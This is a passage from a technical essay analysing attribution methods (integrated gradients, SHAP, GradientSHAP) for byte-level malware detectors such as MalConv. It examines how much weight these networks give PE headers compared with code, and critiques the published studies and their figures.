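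The strong version of the claim was repeated more widely than the careful one. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) reports that MalConv tells malware from benign files by header bytes while "ignoring the bytes present in other sections". Coull and Gardner write that nearly all of MalConv's most influential activations occurred in the headers, and they explain this by its single convolutional layer and global pooling. They are more cautious in their conference slides, where they write that their own findings "partly" contradict the MalConv result. However, Perasso and colleagues, starting from the same empty-file baseline, later found about half of MalConv's squared attribution in the code.

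### The step to a spurious correlation

From their figures, Demetrio and colleagues infer that MalConv relies on unreliable and spurious features. They word this cautiously in the introduction, where MalConv "may" have learned such a correlation, depending on its training data, and more firmly later on. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Integrated gradients measures how much each byte contributes to MalConv's decision.
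2. In the mapped malware sample, DOS header bytes that Windows ignores have nonzero attributions.
3. These bytes are the same in every Windows program, so they can't help to separate malware from benign software.
4. The COFF and optional headers outweigh the other parts of the file, although the malicious content usually sits in the code and data.
5. MalConv has therefore learned a correlation between the label and the way headers happen to look, which has no bearing on whether a program is malicious.

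If the DOS header bytes were strictly the same in every file, as claimed, they could not correlate with the label, even spuriously, because a constant cannot correlate with anything. They could still get large attributions. In the earlier example $f = z_1 z_2$, suppose that $z_1$, a byte of the DOS header, is 0.8 in every file, while $z_2$, a field in the optional header, is 0.5 in one file and 0.1 in another. The outputs are 0.4 and 0.08, and the whole difference comes from $z_2$. But integrated gradients splits each output evenly between the two inputs, so the constant byte gets 0.2 in one file and 0.04 in the other. Products of this kind occur in MalConv because its gates multiply two weighted sums over the same window.

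The baseline causes this: an empty file has no DOS header, so the attributions include the effect of having one at all. Real benign files are the right baselines for finding what distinguishes a malicious file from benign ones. Bytes that match at the same position in both files would then get exactly zero attribution, and any attribution left in the DOS header would reflect actual differences.

DOS headers and stubs vary somewhat, since developers can replace the stub. This weakens the third premise but makes the conclusion more likely, because a spurious correlation requires irrelevant bytes to differ between malware and benign files. The argument needs evidence that such differences existed in the training files, and neither figure provides it. The same study evaded MalConv by rewriting DOS header bytes, which shows that the network reacts to unusual values there, but not that it learned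 to classify ordinary files by them.

The first premise is also weaker than it looks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that any attribution method that is complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing about how a model behaves, even for moderately rich classes of models. (Linear means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.) Integrated gradients has both properties, and identifying spurious features is one of the tasks the proof covers. The flat function from the beginning of this section shows roughly how this can happen. At $x = 2$, with a baseline of 0, $x$ gets the full attribution of 1, but lowering $x$ to 1.5 doesn't change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer, then running the model many times on changed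 inputs. Their theorem doesn't show that the MalConv attributions are wrong, but it does mean that the method's formal properties aren't enough to show they are right.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports an experiment on whether people notice spurious correlations when they see attribution maps. Researchers trained an image classifier on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always appeared in a bamboo forest, then showed people attribution maps and asked them to rate whether they would recommend the model. With two simpler gradient methods, the median rating fell from 4 for a normal model to 2 for the one trained on these backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Malware analysts have an advantage over these participants because they know from the PE format which bytes Windows ignores, so they don't have to judge by eye whether the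 background matters.

That advantage applies only to the DOS header and stub. Apart from the MZ mark and the pointer, these bytes carry almost no information for Windows, so any weight MalConv gives them in distinguishing files deserves suspicion. But the evidence that it gives them weight is a coloured map of a single sample. The large regional totals are for the COFF and optional headers. The claim of irrelevance fails for these headers because Windows needs most of their fields to load the program, and some fields describe properties that an analyst would legitimately consider. Demetrio and colleagues make a milder claim here, calling the locations that MalConv learned "somewhat misleading".

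So the bytes shown to dominate are not plainly irrelevant, though some of the weight on the PE headers may still be spurious. The optional header holds the linker's version number, which has no effect on what a program does, a few bytes away from the address where execution starts. A total for the whole region combines the attributions for both fields. Separating them would require attributions for each field, computed over many malicious and benign files.

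## How the choice of measure changes the header's share

Demetrio and colleagues added up signed contributions in each region, so those in opposite directions offset each other, and their totals may come from a single malware sample. Perasso and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, measured 420 files in a way that prevents this cancellation and found about half of MalConv's attribution in the code. This rules out the claim that MalConv almost ignores code, at least for these files, but header bytes could still count for far more than their number would suggest.

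### Squared attribution in 420 files

The 210 malicious files came from the Speakeasy test set, with 30 files from each of seven families, including ransomware, keyloggers and backdoors. The 210 benign files came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. The benign results therefore cover only Microsoft's own files, which may differ from other benign software.

Perasso and colleagues ran MalConv and the FireEye network, both trained on EMBER, and computed integrated gradients with 50 gradients per file and the empty file as the baseline. They then squared the attributions. If $a_i(x)$ is the attribution of input $i$ in file $x$, the share of region $R$ over a set of files $X$ is

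$$s_R = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{\sum_{i \in R} a_i(x)^2}{\sum_i a_i(x)^2}$$

The fraction is the region's share of one file's total squared attribution, and the outer sum averages it over the files. Squaring prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling. Dividing within each file gives every file the same weight, however large its attributions are.

Malware authors often rename or remove the .text section, so Perasso and colleagues treated the first section marked executable as the code. The table shows their results as percentages. The last column is 100% minus the shares of the four measured regions.

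| Network | Files | DOS region | Slack | Code | Overlay | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 4.93% | 25.67% | 53.88% | 0 | 15.52% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 7.05% | 9.11% | 51.11% | 0 | 32.73% |
| FireEye network | Benign | 2.28% | 40.82% | 48.02% | 0 | 8.88% |
| FireEye network | Malicious | 2.73% | 11.17% | 55.29% | 0 | 30.81% |

The last column includes the PE headers but does not show their share separately. Perasso and colleagues set out to measure regions that should be irrelevant to the decision, and the PE headers are not among them. That omission is unfortunate because Demetrio and colleagues had found that the COFF and optional headers outweighed the rest. The last column also contains the data and resource sections and any executable section after the first. In a program packed with UPX, for example, the first executable section is normally UPX0,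 which takes up no space in the file. The compressed program is in UPX1, so all of its attribution would count as "everything else".

The column does give an upper limit. If all of the remaining 32.73% belonged to the PE headers, the headers' total share for MalConv on malware would be 39.78%, still less than the code's 51.11%. For benign files the limit is 20.45%. On this measure, then, the headers can't outweigh the code on average, though they may in individual files. The lower limits are the DOS shares, so the true figure for malware could be anywhere from about 7% to 40%.

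### Slack, overlay and the aggregate score

Slack accounts for a much larger share of the attribution in benign files than in malware, and Perasso and colleagues suggest that the networks may focus too much on unused space. But the benign files may simply contain more slack bytes, since the paper doesn't report how many there are in either group. The shares also don't show the absolute size of the attributions, because each file's are divided by their total. A benign file that scores near 0 may have only small attributions, so a quarter of its total can be less than a tenth of the total for a malware file.

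Slack bytes also differ from the empty-file baseline, which is all padding, even when they are all zero. MalConv gives a file of zero bytes a 20% malware score, which shows that it responds to zeros. Some of the slack's share may therefore come from comparing zeros with padding, and a zero-byte baseline would remove that part.

The zeros for the overlay are weak evidence that MalConv ignores overlays. A preprint of the paper explained them by saying that most of the files were longer than MalConv's 1 MB limit, which would cut off anything at the end. The published version by Perasso and colleagues corrects this, reporting that 100 of the 420 files exceed 1 MB and 283 exceed the FireEye network's 100 KB limit. Truncation could thus explain many of the FireEye network's zeros, but 320 files fit into MalConv whole. Either these files had no overlay or the overlay got almost no attribution, and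 the paper doesn't report how many had one.

To rank the networks, Perasso and colleagues subtract the DOS, slack and overlay shares from the code share. A positive score means that the code gets more attribution than the three regions they consider irrelevant. They print 0.2939 for MalConv and 0.2502 for the FireEye network. The shares in their own table give different values:

| Network | Benign | Malicious | Average | Printed |
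|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.2328 | 0.3495 | 0.2912 | 0.2939 |
| FireEye network | 0.0492 | 0.4139 | 0.2316 | 0.2502 |

Rounding to four decimals can't account for this, because it could shift the average by at most about 0.00015. Giving malware more weight than benign files would raise both averages, but malware would need a weight of 52% to match MalConv's printed score and 55% to match the FireEye network's. The two networks may have failed on different files, or the table and the scores may come from different runs, but MalConv ranks higher either way.

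The average hides a more important difference between benign files and malware. The FireEye network's code share barely exceeds its combined slack and DOS shares on benign files, but exceeds them by 41 percentage points on malware. A single score also treats the PE headers as neutral. Moving all of a network's code attribution to the PE headers would lower its score, while moving all of its slack attribution there would raise it, although the network would rely more on headers in both cases.

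Coull and Gardner's slides for FireEye (2019) give model depth, the dataset and hierarchical pooling as the likely reasons their network seemed to learn more meaningful features than MalConv. The comparison here helps separate architecture from the dataset, because both networks had the same training collection. The two networks' code shares on malware are close, at 55% and 51%, but the deeper network's DOS share is less than half of MalConv's. Depth may explain some of the difference in DOS share, but the networks also read different lengths of each file, and Perasso and colleagues did not adjust for that.

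### Why the 2019 and 2025 results can both be right

The two studies applied the same attribution method with the same baseline but differed in almost every later step. Demetrio and colleagues added signed attributions, whereas Perasso and colleagues squared them before adding. This choice can change which region ranks highest, even when the attributions are identical.

Suppose ten header bytes each contribute +0.05. Of the 1,000 code bytes, 500 contribute +0.0100 each and 500 contribute −0.0092 each. The contributions add up to 0.9, a clear malware verdict.

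| Measure | Header | Code | Header's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% |
| Sum of squares | 0.0250 | 0.0923 | 21% |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.5 | 9.6 | 5% |

The header ranks first in the signed sum because the code's positive and negative contributions mostly cancel out. The other two measures count contributions in both directions, and the code ranks far ahead in both. The signed sum is a reasonable measure of how far each region pushed the score toward malware on balance, but a poor guide to how much of the file the network was responding to.

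Squaring also biases the shares, because it gives more weight to concentrated attribution. One byte with an attribution of 0.1 counts as much as 100 bytes with 0.01 each, although those 100 bytes have ten times the total attribution. If the header's attribution is more concentrated than the code's, as in the example, squaring raises the header's share, and the sum of absolute values would give the code more than the half that Perasso and colleagues found. They don't report absolute sums, so this is a guess.

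The studies also differed in the files and regions they measured. In the 2019 study, "code" means the section named .text. If that study's totals came from one sample, they could easily differ from an average over 210 samples. The 2025 study gives an average without any measure of spread, so readers can't tell how unusual a sample dominated by its headers would be.

The results contradict only the strongest wording from 2019. Demetrio and colleagues' more careful claim, that the COFF and optional headers outweigh the code, is about signed totals, which nobody has published for the 420 files.

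Canale reports a third set of shares, for a MalConv trained on newer files and reading 2 MB. Canale used gradient-times-input, which multiplies the gradient at the real file by the input values and follows no path from a baseline. It put 86% of the attribution in the body of the file and 0.8% in the DOS header, which leaves about 13% for the rest. The DOS figure is roughly a ninth of the one that Perasso and colleagues found on malware, but the training files, test files and method all differed, so we can't tell which caused the drop. Like the plain gradient, gradient-times-input can give zero to an important input.

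### Total share and share per byte

A region's total share depends on its size. MalConv's DOS region had 7.05% of the squared attribution on malware. If it consists of the usual 128 bytes of header and stub, that is 0.055% per byte. The code had 51.11%. Perasso and colleagues don't report the sizes of the code sections, but for an assumed 200,000 bytes the figure is 0.00026% per byte. The ratio is

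$$\frac{7.05 / 128}{51.11 / 200{,}000} \approx 215$$

Calculated from the same two percentages, the code's total is about seven times the DOS region's, but the DOS region's share per byte is about 215 times the code's.

The ratio of 215 depends on the assumed sizes. With a code section of 50,000 bytes, it falls to 54. Perasso and colleagues also don't state exactly where their DOS region ends, and if it covers only the 64-byte DOS header, the ratio doubles to about 430. The FireEye network reads at most 100 KB of any file, and 100,000 bytes of code within that limit would give a ratio of about 39.

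Because these are shares of squared attributions, the ratio also exaggerates the difference between typical bytes. The square root of 215 is about 15, so the root-mean-square attribution of DOS bytes would be about 15 times that of code bytes.

Max pooling lowers the code's average further, because most code windows never supply a filter's maximum and so get no attribution. If the code's attribution came from 40 windows, or 20,000 bytes, the share per byte within those windows would be ten times the section's average, and the DOS region's share per byte would be about 22 times the code's instead of 215 times. The DOS header's average isn't diluted in this way if the first window supplies the maximum for at least one filter, as Raff and colleagues' count suggests it usually does.

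Canale's DOS share is only 0.8%, but that is also high for the region's size. In a test on 4,000 files from similar sources, the median size was 235 KB. In a file of that size, 0.8% is about 30 times what a 64-byte header would get if attribution were spread evenly across all bytes, or about 15 times if the 0.8% also covers the stub.

Total share is the right measure for claims about what a decision mostly rests on. The code's 51% share is the relevant number for the claim that MalConv classifies files by their headers and disregards the code, even though that share is spread over many bytes. Total share is also the right measure for an analyst explaining an alert, because an explanation limited to the DOS header would leave out 93% of the squared attribution.

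Share per byte is more useful for finding suspicious bytes, such as DOS header bytes that get a lot of attribution even though Windows ignores them. It also matters to an attacker who can change only a few bytes, although high attribution for the current values doesn't guarantee that other values would lower the score. But dividing by size can exaggerate the importance of a tiny region. If the two letters MZ had only 1% of the attribution, their share per byte would still be almost 2,000 times that of the code in the example.

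### When two regions carry the same evidence

Neither measure shows how much the output would change if the region were removed. In the last section's max-pooling example, $f = \max(z_1, z_2)$, suppose a header window has activation $z_1 = 0.9$ and a code window has activation $z_2 = 0.8$. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the header window, although removing that window would only lower the output from 0.9 to 0.8.

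If the header window's activation falls to zero, the filter takes the code window's value instead, and the output drops from 0.9 to 0.8. Removing the header therefore lowers the output by only 0.1, even though the header has 100% of the attribution. Removing the code window alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers the output by 0.9. The output stays high as long as either window remains, but an attribution map would suggest that the filter depends entirely on the header, and removing one window at a time would suggest that it hardly depends on either.

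Attribution can also understate the effect of removing an input. In the earlier product example, integrated gradients gives each input 0.2, but setting either one to zero removes the full 0.4. MalConv contains maxima in its pooling and products in its gates, so a region's attribution can be larger or smaller than the effect of removing it.

Redundancy can also mislead without max pooling. Suppose that the last layer adds up evidence and uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to convert the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The sum is −6 without any evidence, and the headers and the code each add 9, so the score is $\sigma(12) = 0.99999$. Integrated gradients credits the headers and the code with about 0.5 each. Without the headers, the score is $\sigma(3) = 0.953$, and the file still counts as malware. The score falls to $\sigma(-6) = 0.002$ only when the code's evidence is removed as well.

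Canale's results look like a case of this. The body of the file received 86% of the attribution, but the files could be classified as well from their first 4 KB as from their full contents. In a typical program, those 4 KB hold all the headers and the beginning of the first section. Most of the information the body contributes must therefore also be available near the start, at least for classifying this collection. Both a model limited to the first 4 KB and the full MalConv might still fail on files from elsewhere.

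If two regions of a file contain redundant evidence, an occlusion study can miss the detector's reliance on them unless it removes both at once.

### The 2026 proof about SHAP

Redundancy causes a different problem for some versions of SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 and that malware researchers often use. SHAP assigns each of $d$ features a Shapley value,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

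Here $D$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula averages how much feature $i$ changes the output over all orders in which the features could become known.

But a model needs a complete input, so someone has to decide how to fill in the unknown features. Conditional SHAP averages the output over files that agree with the known features. Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from other files, whether or not those values fit the known ones. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that such choices produce very different attributions for the same prediction, although the Shapley value itself is unique.

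Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the classifier never uses. Raff is the lead designer of MalConv. The proof takes a model with two features, $B$ and $R$, whose output $g(B)$ depends only on $B$. With both features averaged out, the expected output is $E[g(B)]$. Once $R = r$ is known, it becomes $E[g(B) \mid R = r]$. Once $B$ is known, learning $R$ changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

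$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[g(B) \mid R = r] - E[g(B)]\big)$$

This is nonzero whenever $R$ helps to predict the part of the output that comes from $B$.

Suppose a malware detector outputs 1 if a program imports a certain function and 0 otherwise, and never reads the DOS stub. Half of all programs import the function, but 90% of those with an unusual stub do. For a program with both, conditional SHAP gives the stub ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2 and the import 0.3, so the stub gets 40% of the credit for a decision it did not affect. Anyone who reads these values as a description of the detector would wrongly conclude that it had learned a spurious correlation with the stub, when the correlation exists only in the data.

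In another collection, perhaps only 10% of the programs with that stub import the function. The stub's value is then −0.2, which counts as evidence for "benign", although the detector and the program are the same. Mohseni and colleagues prove separately that this can happen. They also show that if $m$ features each reveal the same underlying fact and the model uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives all of them equal credit, so the feature the model uses keeps $1/m$ of its original value.

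Their experiments support this less directly. They added exact copies of features to EMBER's extracted features. With one copy of each, the original features lost 49.5% of their attribution in a LightGBM tree model, close to the 50% the theorem predicts. With XGBoost, another tree learner, the loss varied erratically as the number of copies grew, with a median of about 29%. Mohseni and colleagues explain the pattern by how the copies are selected when the trees split the data. That implies the trained trees used some of the copies, whereas the theorem is about copies the model doesn't use. The experiment is therefore good evidence that redundant features change how attribution is distributed, but weaker evidence that unused features receive any.

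### Which attribution methods the proof covers

The proof that a feature can get credit without being used applies only to conditional SHAP. In the stub example, interventional SHAP would give the stub zero, because replacing it with another file's stub never changes the output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum had already argued on causal grounds, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), that this kind of replacement is the right way to drop a feature. They point out that the SHAP software partly does this, as an approximation to the conditional version that its theory requires.

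Mohseni and colleagues also prove that interventional SHAP, which mixes groups of features from different files, produces combinations distributed differently from real files if those groups depend on one another. The resulting values then partly reflect how the model behaves on inputs it never learned to handle. PE files have many such dependencies. For instance, a header from one program combined with code from another may give a starting address outside the code.

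Neither proof applies to integrated gradients, which gives zero attribution to any input that doesn't affect the output. Correlations in the data can't change this, because the method uses only the network, the file and the baseline. A nonzero attribution for a DOS header byte therefore shows that MalConv's output depends on that byte somewhere between the empty file and the real one. A nonzero conditional SHAP value would not support even this limited conclusion.

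Researchers have applied GradientSHAP to the FireEye network. It approximates expected gradients, a method from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, usually real inputs from a reference collection. If a byte the network doesn't use gets zero attribution under every baseline, its average is also zero. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same argument for Shapley values averaged over random baselines. Despite its name, GradientSHAP shares this property with integrated gradients and not with conditional SHAP.

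| Method | How it represents missing information | Can credit an unused feature | Runs the model on unrealistic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | Files that match the known features | Yes | Not if the matching is exact |
| Interventional SHAP | Values from unrelated files | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Straight path from one baseline | No | Yes |
| GradientSHAP | Straight paths from many baselines | No | Yes |

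The last column shows where gradient methods face a critique similar to that of interventional SHAP. The intermediate points these methods use are blends of embeddings that no file produces. Mohseni and colleagues' theorem concerns mixtures of features from separate files, so it doesn't formally cover these blends, but the same worry about unfamiliar inputs applies. Their experiments tested tree models on features such as byte counts and imports, so they don't show how serious this worry is for raw-byte models.

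Exact conditional SHAP would hardly work on raw bytes. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of a file's feature values occurs nowhere else in the data, knowing any one identifies the file, and all features get equal credit regardless of what the model does. A single byte value appears in many files, but a modest number of byte values at known positions will usually match only one file in a collection, and further bytes then don't change the conditional average.

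A measure that avoids crediting unused bytes can still give different header shares for different trained networks. When headers and code carry the same information, a network can learn to rely on either with little effect on accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are collinear in this way, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. It extends the result to conditional SHAP for features with equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. Two equally accurate copies of MalConv could therefore have different header shares, each correct for its own copy. Raff, Demetrio, Perasso, Canale and their colleagues each report shares for one trained copy of MalConv, so it isn't known how much the shares would vary if the network were retrained on the same files.

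## What a deeper network takes from headers, imports and code

A region's share of the attribution shows where a network finds its evidence, but not what it detects there. Coull and Gardner tried to identify the patterns that the FireEye network detects. They used pefile and a disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions, to name the field, function or instruction at each influential location. Most of the influential cues they could name in the finished network are header fields. Names of imported functions also matter, while instructions appear only in the early layers.

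### Three training runs

Coull and Gardner trained the same architecture three times. They trained the small model on 7.27 million files collected between July and November 2016. For the large model, they sampled 15.62 million files from more than 100 million accumulated over two years, so that no malware family would dominate. They trained the third model on the same files as the large one but added dropout, which sets a random share of a layer's values to zero at each training step (10% to 50% here) so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one value. The test set was 16.55 million files from June to August 2018, half of them malicious.

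| Model | Training files | Malware in training | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.27 million | 50% | 0.943 | 0.98 |
| Large | 15.62 million | 20% | 0.919 | 0.96 |
| Large with dropout | 15.62 million | 20% | 0.869 | 0.87 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of flagged files that are malicious and the share of malware that the model flags. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random malicious file above a random benign one.

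The small model did best, although its training files were fewer and older. Coull and Gardner call this paradoxical, but class balance may explain part of it. Given a file with no evidence either way, a well-calibrated model outputs about 0.5 if half its training files were malicious and about 0.2 if a fifth were. At the same threshold, the large model will miss more malware in a balanced test, which lowers its F1. But the small model also has a higher AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The two training sets also differ in size, dates and sampling, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered.

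The large model and its dropout version differ only in the dropout, which raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 4% to 13%. Coull and Gardner considered whether the dropout version needed longer training, but they think this is less likely because its error on validation data had levelled off before the tenth and last pass through the training files.

### Byte values that stand apart

The network first turns each of its 257 symbols into an embedding of ten numbers. If the later layers can use two byte values interchangeably, training puts little pressure on their embeddings to differ. Coull and Gardner therefore expected interchangeable values to cluster and distinctive ones to stand alone. They ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, allowing clusters as small as two symbols. It left 13 symbols outside any cluster in the small model, 31 in the large one and 158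 (61% of all symbols) in the one with dropout.

The small and large models shared several of these outliers: the values 0 to 3, the letters e, o and t, and 0xE8, the "call" instruction on Intel processors. The large model's outliers also included more characters and two loop instructions. Coull and Gardner interpret 0 to 3 as codes for processor registers and conclude that the models favour text and instructions that control program flow.

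That interpretation is doubtful for the values 0 to 3. These values are also common throughout the headers, where section counts, version numbers and sizes are often small integers surrounded by zero bytes. The embedding gives each byte value the same ten numbers wherever it occurs, so it can't show which use made the value distinctive.

### The strongest first-layer activations

Coull and Gardner drew 4,000 files from the large model's training collection, half malicious and half benign, and took the 100 largest first-layer activations in each. The layer applies 96 filters at 102,390 positions, so it produces about 9.8 million values per file.

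In the small model, the top activations for malware gathered at the start of the file, where the headers are. They were more spread out in the large model, and in the model with dropout most of them fell outside the headers, in places where the other two models also had strong activations. For benign files the distribution hardly changed, except that activations were less concentrated at the start in the model with dropout. The small model, which focused most on the start of malicious files, was also the most accurate. Three models are too few to show that one caused the other, but the result does not support the idea that a focus on headers makes a detector worse on ordinary test files.

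Coull and Gardner report five times as many malware activations for the small and large models as for the model with dropout, which is hard to reconcile with this procedure. Taking 100 activations from each of 2,000 malicious files gives 200,000 for any model, so they must have made some further selection that the paper doesn't describe.

They then disassembled the places where the most active filters responded in six ransomware files:

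| Model | A filter that responds to text | A filter that responds to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The characters C, r and @, as in "CryptEncrypt" | Runs containing any "push" |
| Large | The letters r and s, as in "GetProcAddress" | Several "push" instructions, then a "call" |
| Large with dropout | "Directory", as in "CreateDirectoryW" | A particular sequence of "mov" instructions |

The text filters respond to names of Windows functions that the program imports. The instruction filters can detect calls to such functions, because a 32-bit program typically pushes a function's parameters onto the stack before calling it, and a long run of pushes suggests a function with many parameters. However, a convolutional network can't follow the address in a call to the function's name, so it can detect "CryptEncrypt" in one place and a call in another but can't link the two.

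The examples also show the filters becoming more specific, from a few letters to a whole word. But the most active filter in the model with dropout responded only to padding between sections, and only when the padding contained several bytes of value 255. Coull and Gardner found that a single filter produced the vast majority of the top activations in the 4,000 files. If it was this one, much of the shift away from the headers was to padding rather than code. Perasso and colleagues later found a large slack share for the same architecture, at least in benign files.

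A large first-layer activation may not affect the score, because the four convolutional layers that follow can suppress it. So Coull and Gardner also measured which bytes influence the output of the whole network.

### GradientSHAP on six ransomware files

GradientSHAP compares a file with many real files instead of one empty one. The attribution of input number $i$ in file $x$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim B,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

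where $B$ is a collection of background files. In practice, one draws a background file $x'$ and a random fraction $\alpha$, computes the gradient at that point of the line between the two files, multiplies it by the difference between them, and averages over many draws. Coull and Gardner used their 4,000 files as the background and made 1,000 draws. As with MalConv, the calculation has to start after the embedding layer.

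On average, the attributions add up to the file's score minus the mean score of the background files. Half of the background files are malware, so that mean is probably near 0.5, and the attributions for a worm that scores 0.99 would add up to only about 0.49. They explain why the file scores higher than a mix of malware and benign files, not why it scores higher than a benign file.

The choice of background also affects the headers' attributions. Against a background of real files, the letters MZ get exactly zero and the standard parts of the DOS header usually get little. Against the empty file that Demetrio and colleagues used for MalConv, all these bytes can get large attributions. GradientSHAP would therefore have given much of the DOS header little or no attribution even if the two networks had used it in the same way.

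Coull and Gardner applied the method to six files from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit attacks, including loaders and encryptors. They joined neighbouring bytes whose attributions had the same sign into segments, added up each segment, and looked up what the largest segments contained. The paper illustrates the results with the WannaCry worm. Its main cues, from all three models, include these:

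| Cue | Location |
|---|---|
| Checksum of zero | Optional header |
| No certificate table, no exception table | Optional header |
| Well-formed creation date | COFF header |
| .data more than ten times as large in memory as in the file | Section table |
| Section names .text and .rdata | Section table |
| Rich header present | Between the DOS stub and the PE headers |
| Names of imported functions | Normally a section |
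| Import and export tables of an embedded program | A section |

Six of these eight come before the first section. The labels are Coull and Gardner's interpretation of what each segment contains. A segment that covers the checksum field doesn't prove that the network responds to a zero there, and they did not report changing the fields and rerunning the network.

### Why the cues separate malware from benign files

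A zero in the checksum field means that nobody computed the checksum. Coull and Gardner point out that this isn't malicious in itself, but a large fraction of malware has an incorrect checksum, so the field helps distinguish malware from benign files. A convolutional network can recognise four zero bytes in the right surroundings, although it can't recompute the checksum of a whole file.

They saw this cue in the small and large models and report that it "flips" with dropout, so that a non-zero checksum becomes a benign cue. These may be two descriptions of the same cue, because if a non-zero checksum lowers the score, a zero checksum gives a higher score than a non-zero one, as before. The network's inner layers could still represent the cue differently, but its effect on the output would have the same direction.

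The certificate cue shows how a header can contain information about a distant part of the file. A signed program stores its certificates at the end, which the network can't read in any file much longer than 100 KB. But the directory in the optional header has an eight-byte entry with the certificates' position and size, and zeros there mean the program is unsigned. An analyst would also take a missing signature into account, although plenty of harmless software is unsigned.

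The same run of zeros can also indicate a 32-bit program, because the neighbouring entry, for the exception table, is normally empty in 32-bit programs for Intel processors. That could be informative by itself. *Some Malicious PE Stats* (Mertens, 2026) reports that 82% of 690,689 malicious PE files are in the category "32 bits (or other architecture)", but it gives no figure for benign files. Nobody has tested which of the two facts the network picked up.

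*Attributes of Malicious Files* (Yonts, 2012) found creation dates before 1992 or after 2012 in 12.05% of 2.5 million malicious files but in only 0.01% of 65,000 clean ones. A date outside that range is therefore strong evidence of malware. The worm's plausible date is much weaker evidence that it is clean, since about 88% of the malware had plausible dates too.

Unlike the linker version, the names of the imported functions describe what the worm does. The names that stood out were InternetOpenUrlA and InternetCloseHandle, for fetching a web address, and CreateServiceA, for installing a program as a Windows service. According to Panda Security's *WannaCry Report* (2017), the worm first tries to connect to a specific web address and stops if the domain is active. Otherwise it registers itself as a service. Ordinary installers and updaters use the same functions, so their presence doesn't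 prove that a program is malicious.

The cue for an embedded program also matches what the malware contains. BlackBerry (2017) reports that the malware builds a library in memory from 32-bit and 64-bit versions it carries, and Panda Security reports that the worm extracts the program that encrypts the victim's files from a resource. A file that contains another executable is more suspicious than one that doesn't, although installers also contain executables.

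### The Rich header as a sign of Microsoft's linker

In several of the ransomware files, the most important benign segment was the Rich header, the block in which Microsoft's linker records the tools that built the program. This surprised Coull and Gardner because the linker encrypts the block, so they regarded its content as effectively random and useless to a network. They suggest that the network instead detects the block's presence from fixed bytes around it, such as the word "Rich". Its presence shows that the developer used Microsoft's linker, while much malware is built with other tools, such as Delphi.

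Figures from the security company ESET confirm that the presence or absence of a Rich header helps distinguish malicious files from clean ones. *Rich Headers* (Poslušný and Kálnai, 2020) reports the block in 73.2% of about a million malicious files, excluding .NET programs, and in 94.2% of 120,000 clean files. At these rates, in a collection with equal numbers of malicious and clean files, a file with a Rich header would be 44% likely to be malicious and a file without one 82% likely. The block's absence is therefore much stronger evidence than its presence. WannaCry has the block, so the network would be using the weaker evidence.

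When Poslušný and Kálnai discarded files from non-Microsoft compilers and environments, the share of malware with a Rich header rose only to 83.3%. By these figures, those tools account for only about 12 of the 27 percentage points of malware that lack the header. Poslušný and Kálnai attribute the rest to malware authors who removed it, custom packers and similar causes. A missing Rich header can therefore be a sign of deliberate concealment, which is more closely related to malice than the choice of compiler is.

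The encrypted content is also less random than Coull and Gardner assumed. The encryption key is a checksum of the DOS header, the stub and the unencrypted block, so two programs with the same values for all three contain the same encrypted bytes. This happens often. Poslušný and Kálnai list keys that recur in files from Visual Basic 6, AutoIt and the installer builder NSIS, and found that many samples from one malware packer can share an identical Rich header. With millions of training files, a network could have learned some of these byte sequences directly.

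The cue's strength will also vary with the collection. Mertens found a Rich header in only 54% of the malicious files, which came from the public archive Malware Bazaar between 2020 and 2026. That figure includes .NET programs, so it doesn't necessarily mean the header has become rarer in comparable malware.

### What happened to the instructions

Import names appeared at every level of the analysis, if we count the distinctive letters in the embedding. Instruction patterns appeared in the embedding and the first layer but not among the high-scoring segments for the whole network. Coull and Gardner conclude that simple code features matter only at the lowest levels.

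This may be partly due to how they formed segments, which end wherever the attribution changes sign. An eight-byte directory entry or a function name can easily form one segment with a high total, whereas code whose bytes have attributions of both signs breaks up into many small segments. A thousand code segments that contribute 0.0003 each would add up to 0.3, but none would stand out beside a checksum segment of 0.05. Perasso and colleagues added up squared attributions over whole regions and found that code accounted for about half of the total for this network architecture, though in a version trained on EMBER.

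Redundancy is another possible reason. Runs of push and call instructions reflect a program's use of Windows functions, and so do the import names. Zak and colleagues' n-gram experiments suggested that code and imports carry much of the same information. If so, the later layers could rely on the import names and lose little information.

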